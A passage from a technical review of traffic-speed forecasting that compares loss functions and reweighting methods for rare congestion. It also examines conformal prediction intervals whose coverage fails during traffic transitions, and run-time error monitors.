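Judged by the slopes, the larger error has 1.8 times the influence of the smaller one under MAE-Focal loss and 20 times under MSE loss. Gumbel loss is almost the same as MSE loss at both sizes and mainly reduces the influence of errors well below 1 mph. Neither MAE-Focal nor Gumbel loss accounts for how common an outcome is, so a large error gets more weight whether it comes from a rare kind of jam or from chance.

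Balanced MSE, which Ren and colleagues developed, does depend on how common an outcome is. Training processes examples in batches, and this loss compares each forecast *ŷ* with its own outcome *y* and with every outcome *y*′ in the batch:

Balanced MSE loss = (*ŷ* − *y*)² / 2*s*² + log Σ exp(−(*ŷ* − *y*′)² / 2*s*²).

The first term is a scaled squared error. The second term grows when the forecast is close to many outcomes in the batch, so it penalises forecasts of common speeds. The constant *s*² is an assumed noise variance, which Xie and Mallick set to 1 in one version and 9 in another.

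Suppose a batch contains nine outcomes of 65 mph and one of 45 mph, and *s*² is 9. When the actual speed is 65 mph, forecasting 64 instead of 65 adds 0.06 to the first term and subtracts 0.06 from the second, so the loss stays the same. When the actual speed is 45 mph, forecasting 65 instead of 45 raises the loss by 24.4, with 22.2 from the squared error and 2.2 from the nine outcomes at 65 mph. Real speeds vary more, so small errors in free flow still affect the loss somewhat. The traffic version also compares one-hour sequences of speeds instead of single values.

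### What the study counts as congestion

The study reports congestion errors only for detectors where slow traffic forms a distinct group. To find these, Xie and Mallick smoothed each detector's histogram of speeds and looked for a dip at least 10 mph from the most common speed, with more than 10% of readings at speeds below the dip. This left 82 detectors in Los Angeles and 79 in the Bay Area.

An algorithm then marked the moments when the speed at these detectors changed abruptly. The congestion subset consists of those moments and the two readings on either side of each. It therefore tests forecasts around transitions, and can include free-flowing traffic just before a breakdown and leave out the middle of a long jam. Choosing the moments from the recorded speeds also favours forecasters that predict changes too often, because false alarms at other times don't count.

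### How much the errors fell

The table shows errors in mph for GraphWaveNet's one-hour forecasts in Los Angeles.

| Training loss | Overall MAE | Overall RMSE | Congestion MAE | Congestion RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.533 | 7.374 | 9.138 | 14.615 |
| MAE-Focal | 3.595 | 7.216 | 8.815 | 13.932 |
| MSE | 3.846 | 7.069 | 8.725 | 13.100 |
| Gumbel | 3.846 | 7.028 | 8.712 | 13.058 |
| Balanced MSE, *s*² = 1 | 4.060 | 7.232 | 8.811 | 13.061 |
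| Balanced MSE, *s*² = 9 | 4.193 | 7.142 | 8.671 | 12.702 |

Compared with MAE loss, Balanced MSE with *s*² = 9 cut the congestion RMSE by 13% but raised the overall MAE by 19%. MAE-Focal loss cut the congestion RMSE by 5% and raised the overall MAE by 2%. Ordinary MSE loss achieved about four-fifths of Balanced MSE's reduction in congestion RMSE and raised the overall MAE by less than half as much, so the part of Balanced MSE that depends on rarity added little.

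RMSE also favors the losses based on squared error, because they are designed to reduce it. Balanced MSE reduced the MAE of the congestion forecasts by only 5%. Its clearest benefit was for the worst forecasts. The absolute error that 1% of all forecasts exceeded fell from 36.4 to 30.4 mph, while the error that 5% exceeded rose from 15.0 to 15.4 mph.

Using a better network helped at least as much as changing the loss. D2STGNN trained with ordinary MAE loss had a congestion MAE of 8.519 mph, lower than GraphWaveNet's with any of the ten settings. Its overall MAE was also lower, at 3.350 mph.

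Balanced MSE did worse in the Bay Area. With GraphWaveNet, the version with *s*² = 9 raised the overall MAE of one-hour forecasts by 27% and cut the congestion RMSE by only 3%, whereas ordinary MSE loss cut it by 7%. With D2STGNN, the same version raised both errors. Kurtosis loss strongly penalises errors that are unusually large for their batch. In Los Angeles it increased GraphWaveNet's one-hour congestion RMSE to 16.850 mph, so penalising large errors more heavily does not necessarily reduce them.

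Xie and Mallick recommend MAE-Focal loss for keeping absolute error low and Gumbel loss for keeping squared error low. They conclude that these losses improve congestion forecasts without compromising ordinary ones. Across both datasets, both networks and three forecasting horizons, MAE-Focal loss gave a lower congestion RMSE than MAE loss in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.4% to 4.7%, but it also raised the overall MAE by 1% to 3% each time. Gumbel loss beat MSE loss in nine of the 12, but the two never differed by more than 3%.

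The study gives one result per setting and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The same trained network forecasts all three horizons, so the 12 comparisons represent only four pairs of networks. MAE-Focal's small benefit is fairly consistent, but Gumbel's could easily be due to chance. The authors used fixed values for constants such as *β* and *s*² and expect better tuning to help.

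### Imbalanced regression

Balanced MSE is a loss function for deep imbalanced regression, a task that Yang and colleagues named in 2021. They defined it as learning from unevenly distributed continuous values, some of which may have no examples, and predicting well across the whole range. They therefore test on data in which the values are about equally common, unlike speeds on a real road.

A simple remedy weights each example by 1/*p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the number of training examples with the value *y*. This exaggerates the shortage if nearby values have many examples. Label distribution smoothing first spreads the counts over neighbouring values:

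*p̃*(*y*′) = ∫ *k*(*y*, *y*′) *p*(*y*) d*y*.

The kernel *k* is larger when *y* and *y*′ are closer together. The weight is 1/*p̃*(*y*′). Suppose 1,000 readings fall into three speed bins, and the kernel gives half its weight to a bin's own count and a quarter to each neighbour's. The smoothed count at 40 mph is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 900 = 270. The table gives the weights relative to the 60 mph bin.

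| Speed | Examples | Smoothed count | Weight without smoothing | Weight with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 | 30 | 45 | 15.7 |
| 40 mph | 80 | 270 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| 60 mph | 900 | 470 | 1 | 1 |

The 20 mph bin holds 2% of the examples but gets a third of the total weight without smoothing and 23% with it. The 40 mph bin loses most of its extra weight under smoothing because the neighbouring 60 mph bin holds many examples. This reduction makes sense only if examples at 60 mph help the network forecast 40 mph. They may not help much near a breakdown, where 40 mph can be a brief stage between free flow and a jam.

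Yang and colleagues tested the method on estimating age from photographs of faces, using a milder weight based on the square root of the count. On the larger of two datasets, weighting alone cut the mean error for ages with fewer than 20 training images from 26.3 to 22.8 years, and adding smoothing to both the labels and the features cut it to 22.2 years. Errors for common ages hardly changed. On the smaller dataset, the full method cut the error for rare ages from 13.7 to 10.8 years but raised it for common ages from 6.6 to 7.0.

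Feature distribution smoothing deals with the misleading resemblance between the network's features for small children and for 30-year-olds. It calculates the mean and spread of the features in each bin, smooths them across neighbouring bins and adjusts each example's features to match. For a single feature *z* with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted value is

*z̃* = (*σ̃*/σ)(*z* − μ) + *μ̃*,

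where *μ̃* and *σ̃* are the smoothed values. If a bin's mean is 9 and its neighbours' means are 3 and 5, the kernel used above gives a smoothed mean of 6.5. With the spread unchanged, a feature value of 10 becomes 7.5.

These methods help less when a condition is absent from the data. When Yang and colleagues removed some ages from the training set, the two kinds of smoothing together reduced the error by 15% for missing ages between observed ones, but by only 6% for those beyond the observed range.

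Later methods also adjust the features a model learns. *RankSim* (Gong, Mori and Tung, 2022) takes each example in a batch, ranks the others by how close their values are and again by how similar their features are, and penalises differences between the two rankings. On the larger face dataset, this cut the error for rare ages from 26.3 to 25.4 years and for common ages from 7.2 to 6.9. *ConR* (Keramati, Meng and Evans, 2023) pushes apart the features of examples that have different values but similar predictions, and pushes harder when the value is rare. Combined with earlier methods, it brought the error for rare ages down to 21.3 years. RankSim's result suggests that better features can improve predictions for rare cases without making common ones worse, but neither study tested traffic forecasts.

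### Resampling and synthetic examples

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats rare examples, which is much like giving them more weight, and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTER creates synthetic examples by interpolating both the inputs and the outcome between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours. SMOGN does the same if the neighbour is close enough, and otherwise creates the new example by adding random noise to the rare one.

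Interpolation can produce unrealistic traffic. Suppose the speed drops from 60 to 20 mph at 8:00 in one record and at 8:20 in another. A record halfway between them would show traffic at a steady 40 mph for 20 minutes, which appears in neither record. Yang and colleagues found that SMOTER and SMOGN, which create synthetic examples, both increased the error for the rarest scores when the task was to score how similar two sentences are.

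Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, ran a much broader comparison, testing 46 combinations of methods on 42 real datasets and repeating the training 50 times. For neural networks, oversampling worked better than weighting the loss, and discarding common examples generally made results worse. A new oversampling method, crbSMOGN, which decides how many synthetic examples to create based on how under-represented a value is, was among the best for rare values.

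Most methods that improved predictions of rare values worsened predictions of common ones, and larger improvements usually came with larger drops in accuracy on common values. Results also varied widely between datasets, and Wibbeke and colleagues could not predict where a method would work. They tested simple networks on tables with at most thousands of examples, so the ranking may not hold for graph networks trained on months of traffic data.

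They left out Balanced MSE because it assumes all values are equally common in the test data. In *Uncertainty Voting Ensemble for Imbalanced Deep Regression*, Jiang, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues (2023) report that, compared with an ordinary loss, Balanced MSE cut the error for rare ages from 26.3 to 23.3 years on the larger of the two face datasets but raised it from 13.7 to 14.3 years on the smaller one.

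### Why reweighting can cause false alarms

A reweighted loss no longer leads the network to estimate the ordinary mean or median. Suppose the same detector readings precede a jam at 25 mph in 10% of cases and free flow at 65 mph in the other 90%. If jams get *w* times the weight of free flow, a jam whose real probability is *p* has the same effect on training as one with probability

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

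With *w* = 9, a 10% chance of a jam counts as 50%, and the best forecast under squared error falls from 61 to 45 mph. Under absolute error, a weight of 10 is enough to move the best forecast from 65 to 25 mph. The network would then forecast a jam every time these readings occurred and be wrong nine times out of ten.

The extra weight also worsens calibration. With *w* = 9, a network that predicts probabilities would put the chance of a jam at 50%, although jams follow only 10% of the time. A network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation would give a mean 16 mph too low and a standard deviation of 20 mph instead of the correct 12.

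The distortion is smaller when the readings clearly indicate whether there will be a jam. If a jam is 99% certain, a weight of 9 changes the squared-error forecast by less than half a mile per hour. If the chance of a jam is 1%, the forecast falls from 64.6 to 61.7 mph. An underestimate of about 3 mph through most of the day would noticeably raise the overall error. This may partly explain why Balanced MSE raised the overall error in the traffic study, but that is a guess, because Xie and Mallick did not report whether forecasts were too low on average.

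An operator might accept the distortion if missing a jam is much worse than a false alarm. But the same network cannot then supply realistic expected speeds for travel-time estimates. It would be clearer to forecast the probability of a jam accurately and choose the warning threshold separately.

### What weights cannot add

Reweighting provides no new information about the rare regime. Suppose a dataset has 900 independent readings of free flow and 100 of congestion, and each congestion reading gets a weight of 9. A standard formula gives the effective number of equally weighted readings as

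(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360.

Estimates that draw on both regimes become noisier, as if the dataset had shrunk from 1,000 readings to 360, although there are still 100 congestion readings. The problem is worse when the congestion readings come from only a few events. If a record contains eight jams caused by crashes and each gets 20 times the usual weight, a quirk of one jam has as much influence as a feature shared by 20 ordinary jams. The network may then fit those eight jams closely and forecast the ninth badly.

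Weights based on outcomes can also fail to favor rare conditions. An ordinary evening jam gets a large weight because its speeds are low, even if the record contains hundreds like it. The record may contain very few public holidays with free-flowing traffic at 8:00, but these mornings get small weights because their speeds are common, so reweighting reduces the influence of some rare examples. Wibbeke and colleagues also point out that rarity may lie in the inputs, and suggest weighting by combinations of inputs and outcomes. These combinations are much harder to count reliably because there are so many of them.

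Giving extra weight to a rare condition may not help, even when the condition is identified correctly. For accidents in Tokyo, extra weighting gave larger errors than Kitahara and colleagues' main design.

### Ways to reduce the side effects

The simplest correction is to average the forecasts of a weighted network and an unweighted one. In tests by Wibbeke and colleagues, this kept much of the improvement on rare values and recovered much of the accuracy lost on common ones. Averaging reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. For the readings with a 10% chance of a jam, the unweighted network forecasts the true mean of 61 mph and the weighted one forecasts 45 mph, so their average is 53 mph, 8 mph too low.

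Researchers can also apply the weights to only part of the network. *A Survey of Learning with Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (Moukpe, 2023) describes classification experiments in which uneven data was suitable for learning features but harmed the final layer. Researchers can therefore train the whole network normally, then freeze the features and retrain only the final layer with balanced data. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this on the larger face dataset. It reduced the error from 7.2 to 7.1 years for common ages and from 26.3 to 25.1 years for rare ages, but weighting the whole network reduced the error for rare ages more.

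Jiang and colleagues train several output layers, or "experts", on shared features. One expert gives all examples equal weight, and the others weight rare values more heavily. Each predicts a value and its uncertainty, and the method uses the prediction with the lowest predicted uncertainty. On the smaller face dataset, this cut the error for rare ages from 13.7 to 7.8 years without raising it for common ages. Calibration error for rare ages was 3.5, compared with 6.0 for a single network that also predicts uncertainty, but it was still about five times as high as for common ages.

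This method might give little extra warning of a breakdown. In the example with a 10% chance of a jam, the unweighted expert would forecast 65 mph, with an expected absolute error of 4 mph. For an expert that gives jams nine times the weight, the expected error would be 20 mph for any forecast between 25 and 65 mph. The method would therefore choose the unweighted forecast of free flow. This avoids false alarms, but the weighted expert helps only when its estimated uncertainty is lower, and that estimate may be unreliable in a regime with few examples.

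For a network that predicts probabilities, an analyst can reverse the weighting after training:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)).

With *w* = 9, this correction turns a forecast 50% chance of a jam back into 10%. Moukpe describes related methods in classification that adjust a trained network's scores for the frequency of each category. The correction is exact only if the network has learned the weighted probabilities accurately, which is doubtful when it has seen few jams. It also doesn't work for a point forecast, because that doesn't include the probability of a jam.

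## Prediction intervals that hold on average but fail in congestion

A prediction interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 92% of the time in free flow, which makes up 94% of the record, and 60% of the time in congestion, which makes up the other 6%. Overall coverage is

0.94 × 92% + 0.06 × 60% = 90.1%.

The forecaster meets its overall coverage target, but in congestion its intervals miss the outcome 40% of the time. Even if they missed every outcome in congestion, overall coverage would still be 86.5%, only slightly below the target.

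### How split conformal prediction sets the width

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to decide how wide its intervals should be. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any forecaster. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
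2. Train the forecaster on the training set only.
3. Forecast each of the *n* calibration examples and record the absolute error, |*y* − *ŷ*|.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. Call this error *q*.
5. For each new input, report the interval from *ŷ* − *q* to *ŷ* + *q*.

With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 km/h, a forecast of 80 km/h becomes an interval from 68 to 92 km/h.

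The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, although a bad forecaster's intervals are wide. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also shows that, if no errors are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), or one percentage point here.

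The guarantee applies to average coverage across all new cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients to reach 95% overall. Something similar happens in traffic when every interval has the same width. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 km/h in free flow and 15 km/h in congestion. With the 94:6 split between free flow and congestion, intervals of ±7.3 km/h give 90% coverage overall, but about 93% in free flow and only 37% in congestion.

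*Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) found a real example of uneven coverage in forecasts of university admissions in Vietnam. Intervals of constant width covered 83.3% of outcomes on average, but 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another fifth.

### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, a 90% interval would have a 90% chance of containing the true value for every possible input. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are continuous, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average width for almost every input. The exact current combination of readings almost certainly does not appear in the forecaster's past data, and errors at similar readings are evidence about it only if one assumes that similar readings lead to similar outcomes.

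A weaker goal is to guarantee coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases, without naming the groups in advance. Lowering the overall failure rate from α to αδ achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most α. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 6% of the data, this requires 99.4% intervals everywhere. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better, so the guarantee makes intervals too wide for most purposes.

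*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) relaxes the goal in another way, by allowing coverage to deviate from the target by a set tolerance. A traffic manager's most practical option is to choose a few groups beforehand, such as free flow and congestion, and guarantee coverage in each.

### Calibrating congestion separately

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates the intervals separately for each group. In the bell-curve example, free flow would get intervals of ±6.6 km/h and congestion ±24.7 km/h. Both regimes would then have 90% coverage, and the average width would rise only from 14.7 to 15.3 km/h because congestion is rare.

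The drawback of calibrating each group separately is that each group has only its own calibration examples. With eight errors and a 90% target, the required position in the sorted list of errors is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the interval must be infinitely wide. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 examples in the group, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. *Classification uncertainty for transient gravitational-wave noise artefacts with optimised conformal prediction* (2024) calibrates each type of detector noise separately and also notes that this requires a bigger dataset.

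With nine calibration examples, the bare minimum, the interval depends entirely on the largest of the nine errors. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine that might have been drawn, and for about 13% of those sets, true coverage is below 80%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a cautious method for ensuring, with a chosen level of confidence, that the particular calibration set used gives enough coverage. With 600 independent examples, an analyst who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage should aim for 95% intervals.

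At the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, 24 readings from each of eight crash-related jams provide only about as much information as ten independent readings. That is barely enough for a 90% interval and far too little for a 99% interval.

Correlation over time also breaks the assumption of exchangeability. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) proves a limit on how much coverage split conformal prediction can lose as a result, and shows that the loss is about that large in some settings. In simulations with strongly correlated errors, *pyconformal* (2026) found coverage of 85% and 89% for two conformal methods designed for time series, against a target of 90%. Correlation also makes measured coverage less certain. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive how much it can vary by chance, which helps an analyst judge whether 80% coverage in a few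 jams is a real failure or bad luck.

If a group is too small, analysts can merge it with similar groups. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) suggests this for rare combinations of missing inputs, and notes that the guarantee then applies only to the merged group as a whole. Merging jams caused by crashes with ordinary jams would provide enough examples, but the intervals could again be too narrow after crashes.

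The group must also be known when the forecaster issues the interval. An operator knows whether a road is congested now, but not whether it will be in half an hour. If groups are based on current speed, the minutes before a breakdown fall in the free-flow group, where calm periods vastly outnumber them. Groups based on both flow and speed could separate a road near capacity from an empty one, but each group would have fewer examples.

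### Adaptive intervals react after the errors

Calibration on past data also fails when conditions change. In the Vietnamese admissions study, intervals calibrated on 2024 data covered 89.3% of outcomes that year and 74.6% in 2025, after the admission rules changed. *CONTINA* (2025), which forecasts traffic demand, adjusts its interval widths during use because traffic patterns change.

Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known way of doing this, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed failure rate α with a working rate αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

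αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.001, which narrows them.

The method can make intervals less reliable at the start of rush hour. Suppose 115 of 120 intervals contain the observed value during a quiet night. The working rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17, so the forecaster enters the morning peak with 83% intervals. If traffic then breaks down, it takes eight misses in a row, or 40 minutes of five-minute readings, to bring the rate back to about 0.10. Forecasting an hour ahead adds another hour's delay before outcomes are known. A larger γ shortens the recovery but makes the interval widths fluctuate more in ordinary traffic.

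*conformalForecast* (2026) explains that such methods guarantee only a long-run failure rate. The guarantee doesn't apply to each forecast or any particular period, so a week with 90% coverage can include a Monday morning when many intervals miss. It also doesn't apply to a whole series of intervals being right at once. If a forecast for the next hour had twelve 90% intervals and their misses were independent, all twelve would contain the true values only 28% of the time. Real misses cluster, so the figure would be higher, but usually still well below 90%.

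Adaptation also depends on frequent outcomes. A motorway detector supplies one every few minutes, whereas Vietnamese universities hold one admissions round a year.

### Traffic forecasters with good average coverage

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Modeling of Uncertainties for Traffic Forecasting*, made an early attempt to fit intervals to local conditions. Their system, QuanTraffic, starts from conformalised quantile regression (CQR). A network learns to predict a low and a high percentile, such as the 5th and 95th, so the interval can be wider for some inputs than for others. To learn a percentile τ, it minimises the pinball loss:

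- τ(*y* − *ŷ*) if the outcome is above the forecast;
- (1 − τ)(*ŷ* − *y*) if it is below.

For the 95th percentile, an outcome 10 mph above the forecast adds 9.5 to the loss and one 10 mph below adds 0.5, which pushes the forecast up until only about 5% of outcomes exceed it. CQR then widens or narrows every interval by the same amount at each end, calculated from calibration errors. QuanTraffic instead keeps a table with a separate adjustment for each sensor and forecasting horizon. It sets each adjustment by weighing coverage against interval width, so the usual conformal guarantee no longer strictly applies.

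Wu and colleagues tested QuanTraffic on seven public datasets with five kinds of neural network, reserving 40% of the training data for calibration. The table gives averages over the five networks for 90% intervals on the METR-LA and PEMS-BAY speed data.

| | Los Angeles, coverage | Los Angeles, width (mph) | Bay Area, coverage | Bay Area, width (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 86.4% | 15.9 | 87.4% | 7.3 |
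| CQR | 90.6% | 19.2 | 89.6% | 7.7 |
| QuanTraffic | 91.0% | 18.9 | 90.1% | 7.6 |

Split conformal prediction missed its coverage target in both places, probably because traffic in the later test period differed from the calibration data. In Los Angeles, Monte Carlo dropout produced intervals 2.8 mph wide that covered only 31% of observed speeds. As used in this test, the method did not account for the randomness of traffic itself.

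QuanTraffic's average gain over CQR is tiny, but it was built to fix uneven coverage across sensors, which an average doesn't show. For one network on Californian flow data, CQR had 90.9% coverage overall, but coverage at individual sensors ranged from 45% to 100%. QuanTraffic's coverage was much more even. QuanTraffic also came closer to the target when the target was higher. With 95% intervals for one network in Los Angeles, its coverage was 92.5%, compared with 86.5% for CQR.

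The study does not report coverage by traffic regime or time of day. QuanTraffic applies the same adjustment to a sensor's intervals at 3:00 as at 8:00, so any extra width in congestion must come from the percentiles the network predicts. A sensor's intervals could therefore have 90% coverage overall but fall short of that every morning.

In *Unveiling Stochasticity*, Xiong, Fonod and Geroliminis (2026) replace a network's last layer with one that predicts a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and variance. The resulting interval can have separate pieces. If traffic will move at either about 40 or about 100 km/h, the forecaster can report 35–45 and 95–105 km/h, a total width of 20 km/h, instead of a single range from 35 to 105 km/h.

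They tested the layer on five neural networks, using the Los Angeles and Bay Area speed data and simulated traffic on 1,570 road segments in Barcelona. The table compares a single bell curve with the mixture for one of them, GraphWaveNet. Calibration error is the gap between stated and actual coverage. Both calibration error and interval width are averages over ten confidence levels from 50% to 95%.

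| | CRPS, single → mixture | Width, single → mixture | Calibration error, single → mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (mph) | 2.52 → 2.26 | 9.67 → 6.99 | 8 → 1 points |
| Bay Area (mph) | 1.23 → 1.14 | 5.09 → 3.75 | 2 → 7 points |
| Barcelona (m/s) | 0.81 → 0.76 | 3.18 → 2.63 | 5 → 0 points |

The mixture gave narrower and better calibrated intervals in Los Angeles and Barcelona, but worse calibrated ones in the Bay Area. Xiong and colleagues suggest that Bay Area traffic is closer to a single bell curve, but a mixture can represent one too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Overfitting may have made the mixture intervals too narrow, since they generally covered fewer outcomes.

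All these figures are averages over places and times, and the study does not report interval coverage during congestion. In one Barcelona example, congestion started to build 75 minutes into the simulation, and a congested peak appeared in the 30-minute forecast by minute 78, while the ordinary point forecast responded slowly. This result is promising, but it comes from one road in a high-demand scenario.

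Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems in *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data*. It estimates traffic flow on 26,166 road segments in Madrid, using data from fixed sensors and from vehicles that transmit their location. They tested it on the 2,371 segments with sensors, hiding the readings from 60% of them. Their neural network predicts a mean and a variance, and they add Monte Carlo dropout because a network with fixed parameters can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions.

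For forecasts up to an hour ahead, the 95% intervals had 96% coverage on segments with visible sensors and 92% on those with hidden ones. Their widths were about 85% of average flow on the visible segments and 125% on the hidden ones. DeepSTUQ, an earlier system that Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards A Unified Understanding of Uncertainty Quantification in Traffic Flow Forecasting*, had 89% and 81% coverage on the same tasks. It calibrates each forecasting horizon separately, but this evidently did not keep its coverage close to 95% on roads without readings.

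Zhou and colleagues plot errors by time of day, but report only the average coverage and width of their prediction intervals. Their data also cover only August 2024, a holiday month, so the test provides little evidence about the worst rush hours of the year.

In *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Traffic Density Prediction*, Lopes Gerum, Benton and Baykal-Gürsoy forecast how densely vehicles occupied motorways in Chicago and Milwaukee. They called a reading unusual if it was at least three standard deviations from the median for that weekday and hour. They scored unusual traffic separately by CRPS, which combines accuracy and width, rather than by coverage, so the scores do not show how often the intervals failed. For 15-minute forecasts, their network's CRPS in unusual traffic was slightly better than its overall score in Chicago (0.0099 against 0.0105) but 60% worse in Milwaukee (0.0221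 against 0.0138). Over all traffic, the network's 80% intervals contained only 73% of readings in both cities.

### Coverage when traffic is changing

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report coverage by regime in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*. They tested three foundation models (large networks trained on many kinds of time series) without training them further on traffic. For each of the Los Angeles and Bay Area datasets, they drew three sets of 30 sensors from the 50 most congested and used 50 test windows per set.

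A forecast period counted as free flow if every speed in it was above 55 mph, congested if every speed was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. In free flow, coverage of the 90% intervals was close to the target. It was moderately lower in congestion and lowest in transitions. The table shows coverage in transitions for forecasts an hour ahead, before and after four corrections.

| | Uncorrected | Adaptive, shared | Adaptive, by regime | History added | History added, then adaptive |
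|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Los Angeles, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Los Angeles, Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Bay Area, Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

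Adaptive conformal inference with one working rate shared across regimes helped little, because successes in free flow kept offsetting failures in transitions. Using a separate rate for each regime raised coverage by at most 2.9 percentage points.

The "history added" method changes the forecast's shape by replacing some of the 100 possible speeds each model produces with speeds that followed similar readings at the same sensor in the past. It replaces more of them when the past data show a higher chance of a regime change. The lower end of a 90% interval is the 5th percentile, so it drops to jam speeds once more than about five of the 100 values are jam speeds. The method raised coverage by 2.6 to 16.3 percentage points, but no version reached 90%, and the intervals became about 50–80% wider.

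Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that widening an interval cannot correct a forecast with the wrong shape. An interval from 10 to 70 mph contains both jam and free-flow speeds, whatever the shape of the forecast distribution, and their own method works partly by widening intervals. The adaptive methods may have widened their intervals too little in the short test.

The failure may also look worse than it is because the cases are sorted into regimes by the speeds that followed, which nobody knows when making the forecast. If certain readings lead to a jam 8% of the time, a correct 90% interval can leave out jam speeds altogether, and it will then cover none of the cases that did jam. A simple lookup of past speeds, which should give roughly the right distribution for each current speed, had only 82% coverage in transitions, so part of the shortfall probably comes from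 the sorting. But Chronos-Bolt's coverage in the Bay Area was 54.9%, 27 points below the lookup, and sorting is hard to accept as the explanation for that gap. Sorting by speed and flow at the time of the forecast would be a fairer test. It would also show whether calibration by regime could work in practice, because an operator has to choose the interval width before knowing what speeds will follow.

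### Warning signs at run time

Wide intervals are one warning of a possible large error. Operators can also monitor the forecaster for signs that conditions have become unfamiliar.

Disagreement within a deep ensemble is one sign that a forecast may be unreliable. In the Amsterdam ensemble, it flagged only detector failures and gave no warning of difficult traffic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting Using Deep-Ensemble-Based Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Mallick, Macfarlane and Balaprakash, 2024) combines networks with different settings, which should make them somewhat less likely to share mistakes.

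In the Madrid study, Zhou and colleagues tested how well total predicted uncertainty, including the spread from dropout, identifies large errors. They divided the predicted standard deviation by the predicted flow and discarded the forecasts with the highest ratios. As they discarded more, the relative error of the remaining forecasts fell steadily, and it was lower than for the rival systems. However, the ratio tends to be high on quiet roads, so discarding those forecasts raises the average flow. Because relative error is the RMSE divided by average flow, it can then fall even if the error measured in vehicles does not. The link between uncertainty and error also weakened at ratios above 60%, where a warning would matter most, though few forecasts were in that range.

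A second test in Madrid is more convincing. Zhou and colleagues added sensors where predicted uncertainty was highest, and needed about 400 for the forecasts to account for 82.5% of the variance in flow, compared with about 700 when they placed sensors at random. The uncertainty estimates therefore helped to find places where the network lacked information, though this doesn't show that they identify when forecasts are unreliable.

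An input's distance from the training data may also be a sign of a large error, and distance-aware networks build this distance into the forecast. None of these traffic studies tests how well it flags large errors. The experiment with red and white wines suggests that it works for inputs with unusual values but can miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

A recent-error monitor counts how often the latest prediction intervals have missed. Suppose it raises an alarm when at least four of the last twelve readings fell outside their intervals. If misses are independent, the alarm sounds 2.6% of the time when coverage is 90%, and 77% of the time when coverage has dropped to 60%. The monitor works without any theory of why the forecasts are failing, but it cannot warn of the first minutes of a breakdown because misses must accumulate first. Misses also cluster in real traffic, which makes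 false alarms more common than 2.6%. Even at 2.6%, a network of 207 detectors would have about five false alarms at any time.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates *conditional coverage* directly from the inputs and measures excess and insufficient coverage separately, so that they don't cancel out. An operator could use such an estimate as a warning before errors appear, if the past data contain enough similar failures to learn from.

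### When to fall back on a simpler model or a person

After a warning, the system can abstain from forecasting, switch to a simpler model or alert a person. Every warning needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more large errors but also causes more needless fallbacks. Suppose 60 of 1,000 forecasts have large errors, and an operator compares two thresholds. The losses in the table are in units of one needless fallback.

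| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors caught | 50 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Needless fallbacks | 188 of 940 | 19 of 940 |
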